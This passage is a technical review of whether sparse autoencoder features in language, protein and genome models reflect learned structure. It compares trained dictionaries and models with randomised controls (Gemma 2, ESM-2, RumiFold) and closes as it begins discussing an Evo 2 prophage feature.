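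The control shows that high entropy alone proves nothing. Low entropy is ambiguous too, because it describes only the tokens on which a feature fires and ignores those on which it doesn't. For example, one feature in the trained model fires almost only on "you", and its description is about giving the reader advice. It could be a word detector that fires on every "you", or it could fire only where a text gives advice, which depends on context that an untrained network would struggle to use. Its entropy would be close to zero in either case.

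### Does a random network preserve structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why the activations of a network with random weights split into clean features. The input may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the random layers may produce such structure themselves.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions plus a little noise, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

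$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse coefficients $\mathbf{z}$ are the same, so an autoencoder trained on the output could in principle find the same features as one trained on the input. Text is an extreme case because each position holds exactly one token, so $D$ is the embedding table and $\mathbf{z}$ has a single non-zero entry. This works even if the embeddings are untrained, as long as a token has the same embedding each time it occurs. The control violates this condition.

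Real layers also apply non-linear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on artificial data. They drew 512 directions in a space of 256 dimensions, generated data points with about five directions active in each, and passed them through an untrained two-layer network. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the data. They then trained autoencoders on the inputs and the outputs, and measured how much of the variance each reconstructed at a given level of sparsity.

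On the inputs, the autoencoders did much better with the sparse data than with the noise, and with suitable settings they recovered the original directions almost perfectly. On the outputs, they did almost as well with the noise as with the sparse data. A random network's activations therefore look fairly sparse whatever the input, which supports the second explanation. Similarly, embeddings from Pythia and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, were only somewhat easier to reconstruct sparsely than matched noise, and both became easier after a pass through a random network.

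Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates. Preservation seems to explain the description scores better. A network that turns noise into sparse activations makes them easier to reconstruct, but a feature's description scores well only if the feature's firing depends on the text. Preserved token identity provides that dependence, which created sparsity can't. The five variants don't show which effect dominates for reconstruction, because the control feeds noise to a trained network. Feeding an untrained network fresh noise for every token would be a more direct test.

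### Earlier checks and later replications

Testing an interpretation method on a randomised network goes back to work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' weights with random values and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same map, so those maps could not be explaining what the classifier had learned.

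The first results for sparse autoencoders were more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found that features from a single-layer language model were much less interpretable when its weights were randomised. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to predict moves in board games, including chess. Features from these models matched labels for the state of the board, such as whether a knight is on a certain square, much better than features from untrained models did.

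Like InterPLM, the chess experiment differs from Heap and colleagues' in that its labels existed before anyone looked at the features, and no single token determines them. A knight's position, for example, depends on the whole sequence of moves. Bricken and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Heap and colleagues' result. A likely factor is that they trained their autoencoder on the neurons inside the layer, whereas Heap and colleagues used the vectors passed between layers. Each layer adds to these vectors without erasing the embedding.

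*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, with detection as the test. Features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 again reached high scores. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained many autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values and checked whether each feature reappeared in the other runs. They counted a feature as reappearing in a run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About half of the trained GPT-2's features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, but a far smaller share of the random GPT-2's features did.

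This is surprising if untrained models mostly yield word detectors. Every run used the same random GPT-2, so the direction for a given word should have been available each time. One possible reason is that these dictionaries have only 16,384 features, about a third of the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, so each run may learn a different selection or mixture of words. In that case, the check may not work for protein models, where thousands of features share 20 standard amino acids. An untrained protein model could well produce the same leucine detectors in every run.

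Gerasimov and colleagues also compared descriptions within the trained model. The word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of features that almost never reappeared and 11.3% of those that nearly always did. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. Descriptions of surface form are therefore common in trained models too, and you can't tell from a good average score how many of the descriptions are of this kind.

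*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of larger models, without an autoencoder. Trained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral have average AUROCs of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68 for randomly initialised versions. An open-ended search with 200 attempts per untrained model found only one feature, in Mistral. It fired on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", among others, which have nothing evident in common. The search required the tokens to form a coherent group, so a detector for one word would not have counted. According to the paper, the untrained models score above 0.5 because similarities between the input embeddings survive the random layers.

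In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model, and also found high description scores for trained language models.

### Why untrained proteins scored zero

In both studies, autoencoders trained on untrained models learned features that identify the input token, which is an amino acid in ESM-2 and a word or word fragment in Pythia. These features affect the scores in opposite ways.

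A language model would describe a feature that fires on every leucine and nothing else as "fires on leucine", and that description would predict the feature's activity perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. If a kinase domain covers 1% of all residues, only about 1% of the feature's firings fall in it, because leucines occur throughout proteins. Even with a domain-adjusted recall of 1, the feature's F1 for that domain is 2 × 0.01 × 1 / 1.01, or about 0.02, below InterPLM's cutoff of 0.5.

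Much of the difference arises because a written description can be fitted to whatever the feature does, whereas an annotation is fixed in advance. The tokens also matter. A word already has a meaning, so if a database labelled every mention of vegetables in a collection of web pages, the "vegetables" feature of the untrained Pythia would match that concept quite well, and the count for the untrained model would not be zero. An amino acid carries much less information, and most Swiss-Prot concepts depend on the arrangement of many amino acids. The protein result therefore reflects the concepts as much as the score. Single-cell models are closer to the text case because their tokens are genes, each with its own annotations.

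Differences in how the weights were randomised are a less likely explanation, because shuffling and redrawing both keep the weights' scale and destroy their arrangement. Model size is harder to rule out, since Simon and Zou used a model with only 8 million parameters, and the gap between trained and untrained text models is larger at small sizes. Running the description pipeline on the features of the shuffled ESM-2 would directly test the explanation above. If it is correct, the shuffled model's amino acid features should score at least as well as the trained model's domain features.

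If a study of a protein or genome model reports only that a language model could describe its features and predict their activity, readers can conclude that the features respond to regular properties of the input that words can capture. The control with fresh noise shows that random firing would not produce such scores. But the scores don't show that the protein or genome model learned those properties in training, or that it represents any biology beyond the sequence itself, even if the descriptions mention kinases or binding sites. A language model may well add biological detail to a feature that only detects an amino acid.

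To support a stronger conclusion, the study would need to run an untrained model through the same pipeline and examine individual features as well as averages. Token entropy is less helpful for proteins than for text. Many zinc fingers bind their zinc ion with cysteines and histidines, so a feature that fires only on those zinc-binding residues has low entropy, even though identifying them requires context. Counting how often the feature is inactive on the same amino acids elsewhere is more informative. Whatever its description, a feature that fires on the cysteines of zinc fingers but on almost no others must depend on more than amino acid identity.

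## Random dictionaries on trained models: Gemma 2 and RumiFold

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise only the dictionary. The activations then still carry everything the model learned, including any biology, whereas those of an untrained model carry only information about its input. A random dictionary can therefore match concepts the model has learned. If ESM-2 places the residues of kinase domains far from all others in its activation space, a few of ten thousand random directions will point roughly towards them, and features with those directions will fire mostly on kinases. Such a match is evidence that the model represents kinases, but not that training the dictionary helped to find them.

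### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues ran this control on text models in a paper first released in February 2026. They began with their artificial data, in which each vector is a weighted sum of about 20 of the 3,200 known directions. The autoencoders also had 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time.

Three of the four kinds of autoencoder had recovered fewer than a tenth of the directions when most were rare, and they did no better when all directions were equally common. One of the three, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. It explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its features. The fourth kind, TopK, keeps the largest activations for each token separately, and it recovered 99.9% of the directions. A small change in the method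 therefore determined whether the features matched the true directions, and the other three autoencoders' mismatch could not be detected from their reconstruction scores.

### Three partly random dictionaries

The main experiment uses Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer open language model from Google. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the 2,304 numbers that represent each token at layer 12, using 500 million tokens of web text. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions in which part of the dictionary stays at or near its random starting values. The scores below are averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features.

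| Version | What is random | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay within a cosine of 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights, but not thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

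Of these tests, sparse probing is the most similar to matching features with a database. For each concept, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes, the test picks the features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a simple classifier on only those features. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

Causal editing tests whether features control separate facts. The experimenter replaces some of the features active on "Paris" with those active on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the other facts unchanged.

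A language model tested interpretability by describing 200 features from each dictionary and then predicting which passages would activate them. It was right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 70%.

The abstract's claim that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is based on the best baseline for each score. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, with one feature or five, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on everything else. No single baseline comes close on all four tests. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for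 causal editing. Where the difference was not significant, three runs per version are too few to show that the two versions are equal.

The soft-frozen decoder, which does best overall, is much less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given target. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying fully within reach is below one in 10^315. Their calculation is correct for exact alignment, but every direction can still align partially with a target.

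In the paper's own results, explained variance is 0.43 when the directions are fixed at uniformly random values and 0.69 when they can turn by 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95), which closes about 60% of the gap to full training. Causal editing rises from 0.56 to 0.68, but single-feature probing does not improve, going from 0.67 to 0.64. The soft-frozen decoder therefore shows that high scores don't require precise directions, but it doesn't show that they are possible without learning any directions.

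The causal editing scores also need a baseline. A dictionary that changes nothing should score about 0.5, since it fails to change the target fact but leaves the others alone. One of the frozen decoders on Llama failed to train, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On Llama and on Gemma's layer 19, nearly all versions score between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test barely distinguishes between dictionaries. On Gemma's layer 12, the fully trained dictionary scores 0.72 and the frozen decoder scores 0.55, so the frozen decoder's margin over 0.5 is only about a quarter as large.

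### Why a frozen random decoder still does well

The decoder is frozen in this experiment, but the encoder's roughly 170 million weights are still trained. The encoder determines when each feature fires. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when features fire, so freezing the decoder affects them only through what the encoder learns.

Explained variance does depend on the decoder's directions, but a large random dictionary can reconstruct any vector fairly well if the encoder may choose which directions to use. The cosines between an activation vector and 73,728 random directions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or 0.021. The 160 largest average about 0.065. If $c_j$ is the cosine of the $j$-th chosen direction, the best weighted sum of the chosen directions explains roughly

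$$\frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{160} c_j^2$$

of the vector's squared length. The denominator accounts for the parts of the chosen directions that point elsewhere. Here $S$ is about 0.69, so the result is 0.41, close to the measured 0.43. The same calculation for Llama, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 features, gives 0.30, and the measured values are 0.27 and 0.29. By contrast, 160 random directions chosen without looking at the vector would explain only 7% in Gemma.

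The calculation would give the same result for a vector of pure noise, so an explained variance of about 0.4 at this size is not evidence that the dictionary has found anything. For the artificial data, the formula gives a little over 0.6, not far below the 0.67 that BatchTopK reached with almost none of the right directions.

The frozen decoder in the table does better than 0.43 because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, rather than uniformly at random. The directions therefore favour the parts of the space where activations vary most. This makes the decoder a stricter baseline, but it also means the baseline already contains some information about the model.

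The share of the reconstruction that comes only from choosing among directions, without training them, varies with the data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same baseline on vectors that summarise satellite observations. In one set of vectors, choosing 16 of 1,024 random directions for each pixel explains 78% of the variance, more than the 70% explained by the first 16 principal components. In another set, random directions explain 54% and principal components 52%, while a trained dictionary explains 91.6%. Training matters far more for the second set, which the trained dictionary's score alone would not show.

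A frozen encoder is a harder test for anything that depends on when features fire. Each feature responds to a random projection of the activations, and training adjusts only its threshold. A feature can still match a concept if the model separates that concept strongly. Suppose the average activation vectors of positive and negative examples lie ten standard deviations apart, with equal spread in all directions. Along a typical random direction, the separation is only about 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. Along the best of 73,728 directions, it would be about 0.9 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.74. Searching a large dictionary can therefore find a moderately good match even when a typical direction is nearly useless. Korznikov and colleagues give the same reason for the high probing scores of their baselines.

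### A permuted decoder and a fully random dictionary

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) goes further and removes training from the dictionary altogether. It examines six tests in SAEBench, a standard collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. It starts from a published autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and 125 active per token, and makes two damaged versions. The first keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder's directions among the features, so each feature fires as before but contributes the wrong direction. The second has random weights throughout, with a single threshold set so that about 125 features are active.

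| Benchmark | Trained | Permuted decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Larger probing suite, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

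The permuted decoder leaves the first three scores unchanged because those tests never use the decoder. The other three tests change or remove features and measure the effects, so they detect the damage. But Chanin advises against using two of them. Targeted probe perturbation removes features tied to one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes get worse, and spurious correlation removal tries to delete a misleading cue from a classifier. With some settings, both give lower scores to autoencoders that have trained for longer. The drop in the targeted probe perturbation score is also small compared with its noise, since the trained score of 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.029 across repeated runs.

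The fully random dictionary scores lower on all six but still reaches about 0.74 on both probing benchmarks. If guessing gives 0.5, its margin over guessing is roughly two thirds of the trained dictionary's. Chanin calls this a no-information floor and warns that someone could mistake such a dictionary for a weak but meaningful one. The name is slightly misleading because the activations contain a lot of information, and a classifier on five random projections of them can use what Gemma learned even though the dictionary is untrained.

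The two papers use different baselines for causal editing, and their results seem to contradict each other. Korznikov and colleagues find that a random baseline equals a trained dictionary, but that baseline is the soft-frozen decoder, in which the encoder and much of each direction are learned. Chanin's random dictionary has no learned directions, and he finds a drop from 0.70 to 0.29. The papers' results are similar when their baselines are similar. With five features, Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scores 0.12 below full training (0.73 against 0.85), and Chanin's random dictionary scores 0.11 below (0.74 against 0.86), although the dictionaries differ in size and the tests use different datasets.

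Based on Chanin's repeated runs, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 in single-feature probing score before the gap is reliable. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.03 is below that threshold, but the frozen encoder's deficit of 0.08 is well above it. On artificial data, probing scores tended to rise with the number of correctly recovered directions, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for single features. Probing can therefore help rank dictionaries, but a good score alone does not show that a dictionary is good.

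An untrained dictionary can also do well on these tests if it is built from the model's raw dimensions. *The Signs Were Always There* builds one this way for Gemma 3-4B and compares it with published autoencoders on four probing datasets. With 50 features per concept, it matches the autoencoders at three of four layers. With one feature per concept, it still matches them at one layer (0.795 against 0.797). The single-feature result is more surprising, because a classifier that can combine 50 features mostly measures what the activations contain.

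The usual scores for biological annotations, such as F1, AUROC and enrichment, also depend only on when features fire. Shuffling the decoder cannot change these scores, and freezing it during training still lets the encoder learn the concepts. The useful control for annotation agreement is therefore a dictionary with a random encoder and the same number of features and sparsity as the trained dictionary.

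### RumiFold's labelling rule

*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) builds a comparison of this kind into its definition of a match. The RumiFold model, released in November 2026, is a version of the language model Qwen3-8B that also predicts protein structures. It receives one vector per residue from ESM-C, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters, and processes the whole protein in two passes trained to predict its fold. When it answers a question about the protein, it reads the vectors that its layers stored during the second pass, which Lu and colleagues call the folding memory.

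They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the part of this memory that carries content (the "values" of the attention layers). The autoencoder for the final model leaves 9% of the variance unexplained. When they replaced the original memory with its reconstruction, the F1 of RumiFold's predicted Gene Ontology terms fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. The features therefore preserve nearly all the information needed to predict these terms, although this doesn't show that individual features are meaningful.

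Lu and colleagues labeled the features using Swiss-Prot annotations for 100,000 proteins. The annotations cover 562 concepts for residues, such as binding sites and modifications, and 8,714 for whole proteins, such as families and Gene Ontology terms. To get a concept's label, a feature has to beat an equally large untrained dictionary at predicting the concept, and the comparison uses held-out proteins. Unlike a fixed cutoff such as InterPLM's F1 of 0.5, this threshold is higher for concepts that are easier to match by chance.

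Under this rule, 13.7% of the active features in the final model get a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features match a protein family or domain and fire at only a few positions in each protein that has it. Only around 1% match a particular type of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96) or cysteines in disulfide bonds (F1 of 0.75).

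The 1.1% is low partly by design, because the untrained dictionary's own scores determine the threshold for a label. It doesn't show that random directions rarely match biology, and it can't serve as the missing random baseline for InterPLM. Read literally, the rule would label none of the untrained dictionary's features, since a dictionary can't outperform itself. The 1.1% presumably comes from a second random draw, or from a threshold somewhat below the best untrained feature's score. Either way, it estimates how often the rule labels a feature that training did not shape.

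Per thousand features, the rule assigns labels to 137 in the trained dictionary and 11 in the untrained one. If trained features pick up chance labels at the same rate, about 11 of the 137 labels, or 8%, are false. The true share of misleading labels could be higher, because this estimate assumes that a trained feature with no real match is as likely to pass as an untrained feature. Trained features often respond to a single protein family, so anything the family shares, such as a cofactor or a location in the cell, becomes a possible label. Random directions spread over many families, which leaves fewer shared properties that could become labels.

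An untrained feature's label may also be correct, because the memory comes from a trained model and a random direction can respond to a large protein family. Finding such a label would not have required a trained autoencoder. The 8% is therefore better understood as the share of labels that random directions could also produce.

### The input encoder as a baseline

A random dictionary cannot show where the information in RumiFold's memory came from. RumiFold starts from ESM-C vectors, and ESM-C was already trained on a large collection of proteins, so a feature for zinc-binding cysteines in the memory may come from ESM-C. Lu and colleagues therefore trained another autoencoder on the ESM-C input and labelled its features in the same way. They also counted how many concepts have a dedicated feature.

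| Autoencoder trained on | Features labelled | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold memory, before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold memory, after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

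The first row shows that 21.3% of the input's features are labelled, most of them family detectors. That is a larger share than RumiFold's 13.7%, so the share of labelled features is not evidence that RumiFold added anything to what it received. Without the first row, the difference between 13.7% and 1.1% would look like evidence that RumiFold had learned the labelled biology.

Coverage, which doesn't count duplicate features, gives a different result. The number of active-site concepts with their own feature rises from 7 to 13 and then to 19, and binding sites and domains follow the same order. The memory seems to have fewer features for recognising families and more for the residues that do the chemistry. But the active-site counts are small, and if they were independent, the step from 7 to 13 would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The untrained dictionary has no coverage figures, so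 it's unclear how many concepts random directions would cover.

Lu and colleagues attribute the extra site features to folding, but their design doesn't isolate its effect. Before its Gene Ontology training, RumiFold was trained on functional labels from Swiss-Prot, including active sites for 26,450 proteins and binding sites for 50,319. The 13 active-site features may therefore reflect training on the same kind of annotation later used to score them. ESM-2 and the other models in InterPLM-style studies were not trained on such labels.

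They also trained a version only to fold, which avoids this problem, but tested it with classifiers that read the whole vector, not autoencoders. For active sites, the area under the precision-recall curve rises from 0.71 with ESM-C vectors to 0.79 after training to fold on one split of the data, and from 0.86 to 0.92 on another. When the test proteins come from families absent from the training data, it falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Training only to fold seems to make active sites easier to identify in familiar families, but not in new ones.

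The choice of layer also affects the baseline. RumiFold reads only the last layer of ESM-C, so that layer is the right comparison for what RumiFold adds to its input, but a weak one for the information in ESM-C as a whole. When Lu and colleagues predicted a protein's description by copying its nearest neighbour's, the last layer scored 33.5 on a measure of word overlap and an earlier layer scored 45.9. An autoencoder on the earlier layer might well cover more than 7 active sites.

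*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies the same principle to ESMFold, a structure predictor that takes its input from ESM-2. It trains dictionaries on both the folding layers and the ESM-2 layers that feed them, and measures what the folding layers add. Studies that interpret only the later model can't separate what it adds from what it receives from the earlier one.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder on layer 60 of the same 6-billion-parameter ESM-C model, again with 16,384 features and 64 active. A system of GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of every feature and assigned 1,189 to catalytic function. In RumiFold's comparison, the rule labelled 21.3% of the features from the last layer, and 7 of 69 active-site concepts had a dedicated feature. The layers differ, and a feature can be meaningful without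 matching any Swiss-Prot concept, so the share of features described isn't directly comparable with the share labelled. But unlike the labelling rule, which can leave a feature unlabelled, a language model can describe any feature.

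## Single units and dense embeddings: ESM-2 concept probes and an Evo 2 prophage feature

The claim that a sparse autoencoder helps researchers find biology in a model can mean two things: that one feature isolates a concept better than one neuron does, or that the features together predict the concept better than the model's full activation vector, often called the dense embedding. The first claim has to be tested by comparing single units, and the second by comparing a classifier trained on the features with one trained on the dense embedding.

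The second claim can't be literally true. The autoencoder computes its features from the dense vector, so they can't add information, and they usually lose some because reconstruction is imperfect. Researchers test a weaker claim, that a classifier might still do better with the features if they present the information in a form that is easier to learn from, especially when there are few labelled examples.

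### How to choose one unit per concept

Hinjos and Urcelay test the first claim on two ESM-2 models, with 8 million and 650 million parameters. They compare InterPLM's released features, the neurons of ESM-2's feedforward blocks, the dimensions of its residual stream, and the hidden units of a generative latent prior, which they call meta-neurons. A generative latent prior is a separate network that learns to turn random noise into realistic activations. Luo and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2026, and Hinjos and Urcelay adapted it to ESM-2.

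The test covers 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, fixed before any unit was scored. For each concept and each kind of unit, it uses half of the proteins to find the 512 units whose average activation differs most between annotated and unannotated residues. A simple classifier is fit to each of these units, and the unit with the best AUROC in cross-validation on that same half is selected. Only this unit is scored on the other half of the proteins.

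The negatives are unannotated residues from the same proteins as the annotated ones. Suppose a unit fires on every residue of every protein that has a kinase domain. These proteins contain 2% of all residues, half of them inside the domain. If the negatives came from all proteins, the unit would fire on only about 1% of them, and its AUROC would be 0.995. With negatives from the same proteins, it fires on every negative, and its AUROC is 0.5.

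### Features and neurons in ESM-2

The table gives the average AUROC of the chosen units. The last two columns give the larger model's results for the two largest groups of concepts.

| | 8M model, all 110 | 650M model, all 110 | 650M, domains and motifs (92) | 650M, chemical modifications (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.972 |
| InterPLM features | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.944 |
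| Feedforward neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.867 | 0.781 |
| Residual-stream dimensions | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.755 |

In the smaller model, features score only 0.012 higher than residual-stream dimensions. Simon and Zou called these dimensions "neurons" and counted 15 concepts matched by them, compared with 143 matched by features. Feedforward neurons score higher than features. In the larger model, features and residual-stream dimensions score equally.

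Much of the difference between the two studies could come from the choice of score. A feature that fires on 74% of a concept's residues and nowhere else has an AUROC of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.85. A neuron has the same AUROC if its values follow two overlapping normal distributions, one for annotated and one for unannotated residues, 1.6 standard deviations apart. But if the concept covers 1% of residues, no threshold gives that neuron an F1 much above 0.2. A feature can therefore match a neuron's AUROC while producing far fewer false positives.

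AUROC can also underrate features. A feature that fires on 1% of a domain's residues and nowhere else has an AUROC of about 0.51, although its domain-adjusted F1 can be 1. Hinjos and Urcelay did not calculate F1 for the full set of concepts, and they say the ranking might change with the score.

The type of neuron matters too. A feedforward block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which encourages the use of single neurons for single purposes. The residual stream has no such step. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that feedforward neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that about 100 of them can control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. In the smaller ESM-2, feedforward neurons are clearly the stronger baseline, but InterPLM did not include them.

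Features lead most clearly on chemical modifications in the larger model, but detecting amino acids would be enough to produce that lead. For example, phosphotyrosine is a modified tyrosine, and tyrosines make up about 3% of residues. A unit that fires on every tyrosine would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.985 for phosphotyrosine without distinguishing modified tyrosines from others. The best features score 0.991 in the smaller model and 0.937 in the larger one. For N-linked glycosylation, which attaches a sugar to asparagine, an asparagine detector would score about 0.98, and the best features score 0.985 in the smaller model and 0.976 in the larger one.

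Hinjos and Urcelay excluded concepts that are amino acid identities but kept modifications that occur on only one amino acid. Most negatives taken from the same protein are other amino acids, so they don't control for amino acid identity. Comparing phosphorylated tyrosines only with other tyrosines would control for it. Until someone does this, the features' lead on modifications is weak evidence of learned biology, because features of the weight-shuffled ESM-2 also detect single amino acids.

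Their results for ten properties of whole proteins, such as hydrophobicity and charge, fit the same explanation. The best features' rank correlations with these properties average 0.60 in the smaller model and 0.57 in the larger one, compared with 0.48 and 0.37 for residual-stream dimensions. All ten properties are calculated directly from the amino acid sequence.

Position in the protein is another confounder. Transit peptides, which direct proteins to mitochondria or chloroplasts, lie at the start of the chain, so a unit that fires on the first few dozen residues of any protein would separate them well from the rest of the protein.

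### One meta-neuron against twenty features

Meta-neurons beat features on 104 of the 110 concepts in the smaller model and 105 in the larger one. Hinjos and Urcelay have an interest in this result, because they adapted the method to proteins and released the trained networks. The method also has far more candidates than each InterPLM dictionary, which has 10,240 features. Judging by the layer widths they give, the search covers about 92,000 meta-neurons in the smaller model and 369,000 in the larger one, counting each unit once at each of three noise levels. Hinjos and Urcelay acknowledge the larger pool but do not correct for it.

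However, they tested whether the meta-neurons contain anything new. For each concept on which a meta-neuron scored higher, they trained a classifier on the 2, 5, 10 or 20 features that differ most between annotated and unannotated residues. With up to 20 features, the classifier matched the meta-neuron on 94 of the 104 concepts in the smaller model and 101 of the 105 in the larger one. On most of the remaining concepts it fell only slightly short, and the median gap was about 0.004. The largest gap was 0.171, for one type of active site.

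They conclude that the meta-neurons mostly concentrate information that the dictionary spreads over several features. So for most concepts, a low score for the best single feature does not mean that the dictionary has lost the concept. In the smaller model, only 7 concepts needed 2 features to match the meta-neuron, while 64 needed 10 or 20.

But we can't tell from this test whether training the dictionary was necessary, because a classifier on 20 random directions can also combine weak signals. Hinjos and Urcelay didn't test a random dictionary or an untrained ESM-2.

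### Interpretability as judged by a language model

A feature can also be easier to describe than a neuron. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, concluded that features are more interpretable than ESM-2 neurons. According to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the researchers expanded representations of about 480 neurons into about 20,000 features. The language model Claude then compared the features with known properties of each protein, such as its family, molecular function or location in the cell, and described the features in plain English. The features most often encoded protein families and certain functions, including metabolic processes.

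This is different from locating a binding site. A unit that fires for one protein family can get a clear description even if it carries no information about which residues matter. Such a unit would fail the test with negatives from the same protein. The comparison with neurons supports the claim that the autoencoder's units are easier to describe. It doesn't show that the described biology comes from ESM-2's training, since descriptions hardly separated trained from untrained text models in Heap and colleagues' experiments.

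Human raters reached a similar verdict in a study by Adams and colleagues. Deep Paper, a website that summarises research, reports that experts who did not know which units they were seeing rated roughly 80% of features as interpretable, but very few ESM neurons. Blinding prevents raters from deliberately favouring features, but they can still rate a simple amino acid detector as interpretable, and they would be right to.

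### Features against the dense vector

The most thorough test of the second claim comes from research on language models. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They also trained five standard types of classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the dense vector.

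They then asked whether adding the feature classifier as an option would help a researcher who always picks the method with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would fall slightly. Adding the classifier also brought no average gain when they used fewer examples, made one class rare or corrupted some labels.

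When the inputs changed between training and testing, the feature classifier often did worse than logistic regression on the dense vector. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translation, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A protein feature could fail in the same way on distant relatives of the proteins used to select it.

The choice of dense baseline changed the result. In one comparison, the feature classifier could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the dense classifier used only the last token. The feature classifier did better on 19.6% of the datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the dense classifier combine tokens too, that share fell to 8.7%. Researchers face the same choice in biology whenever they reduce a whole protein or stretch of DNA to one vector.

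In one experiment on faulty labels, a single feature did better than a classifier on the dense vector. The feature, which responds to ungrammatical text, fired on sentences that a standard dataset labels as grammatical, and many of them were ungrammatical. The dense classifier also exposed such errors, so finding them did not require an autoencoder. But on the mislabelled sentences, the feature agreed with the corrected labels more often, possibly because it was learned without the faulty ones. Swiss-Prot has many missing annotations, so this advantage could matter for proteins, although the experiment covers only one dataset.

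### The prophage feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, trained on DNA from all domains of life. Its developers reported a feature, f/19746, that activates on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this feature detects prophages, using 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species with 386 annotated prophages.

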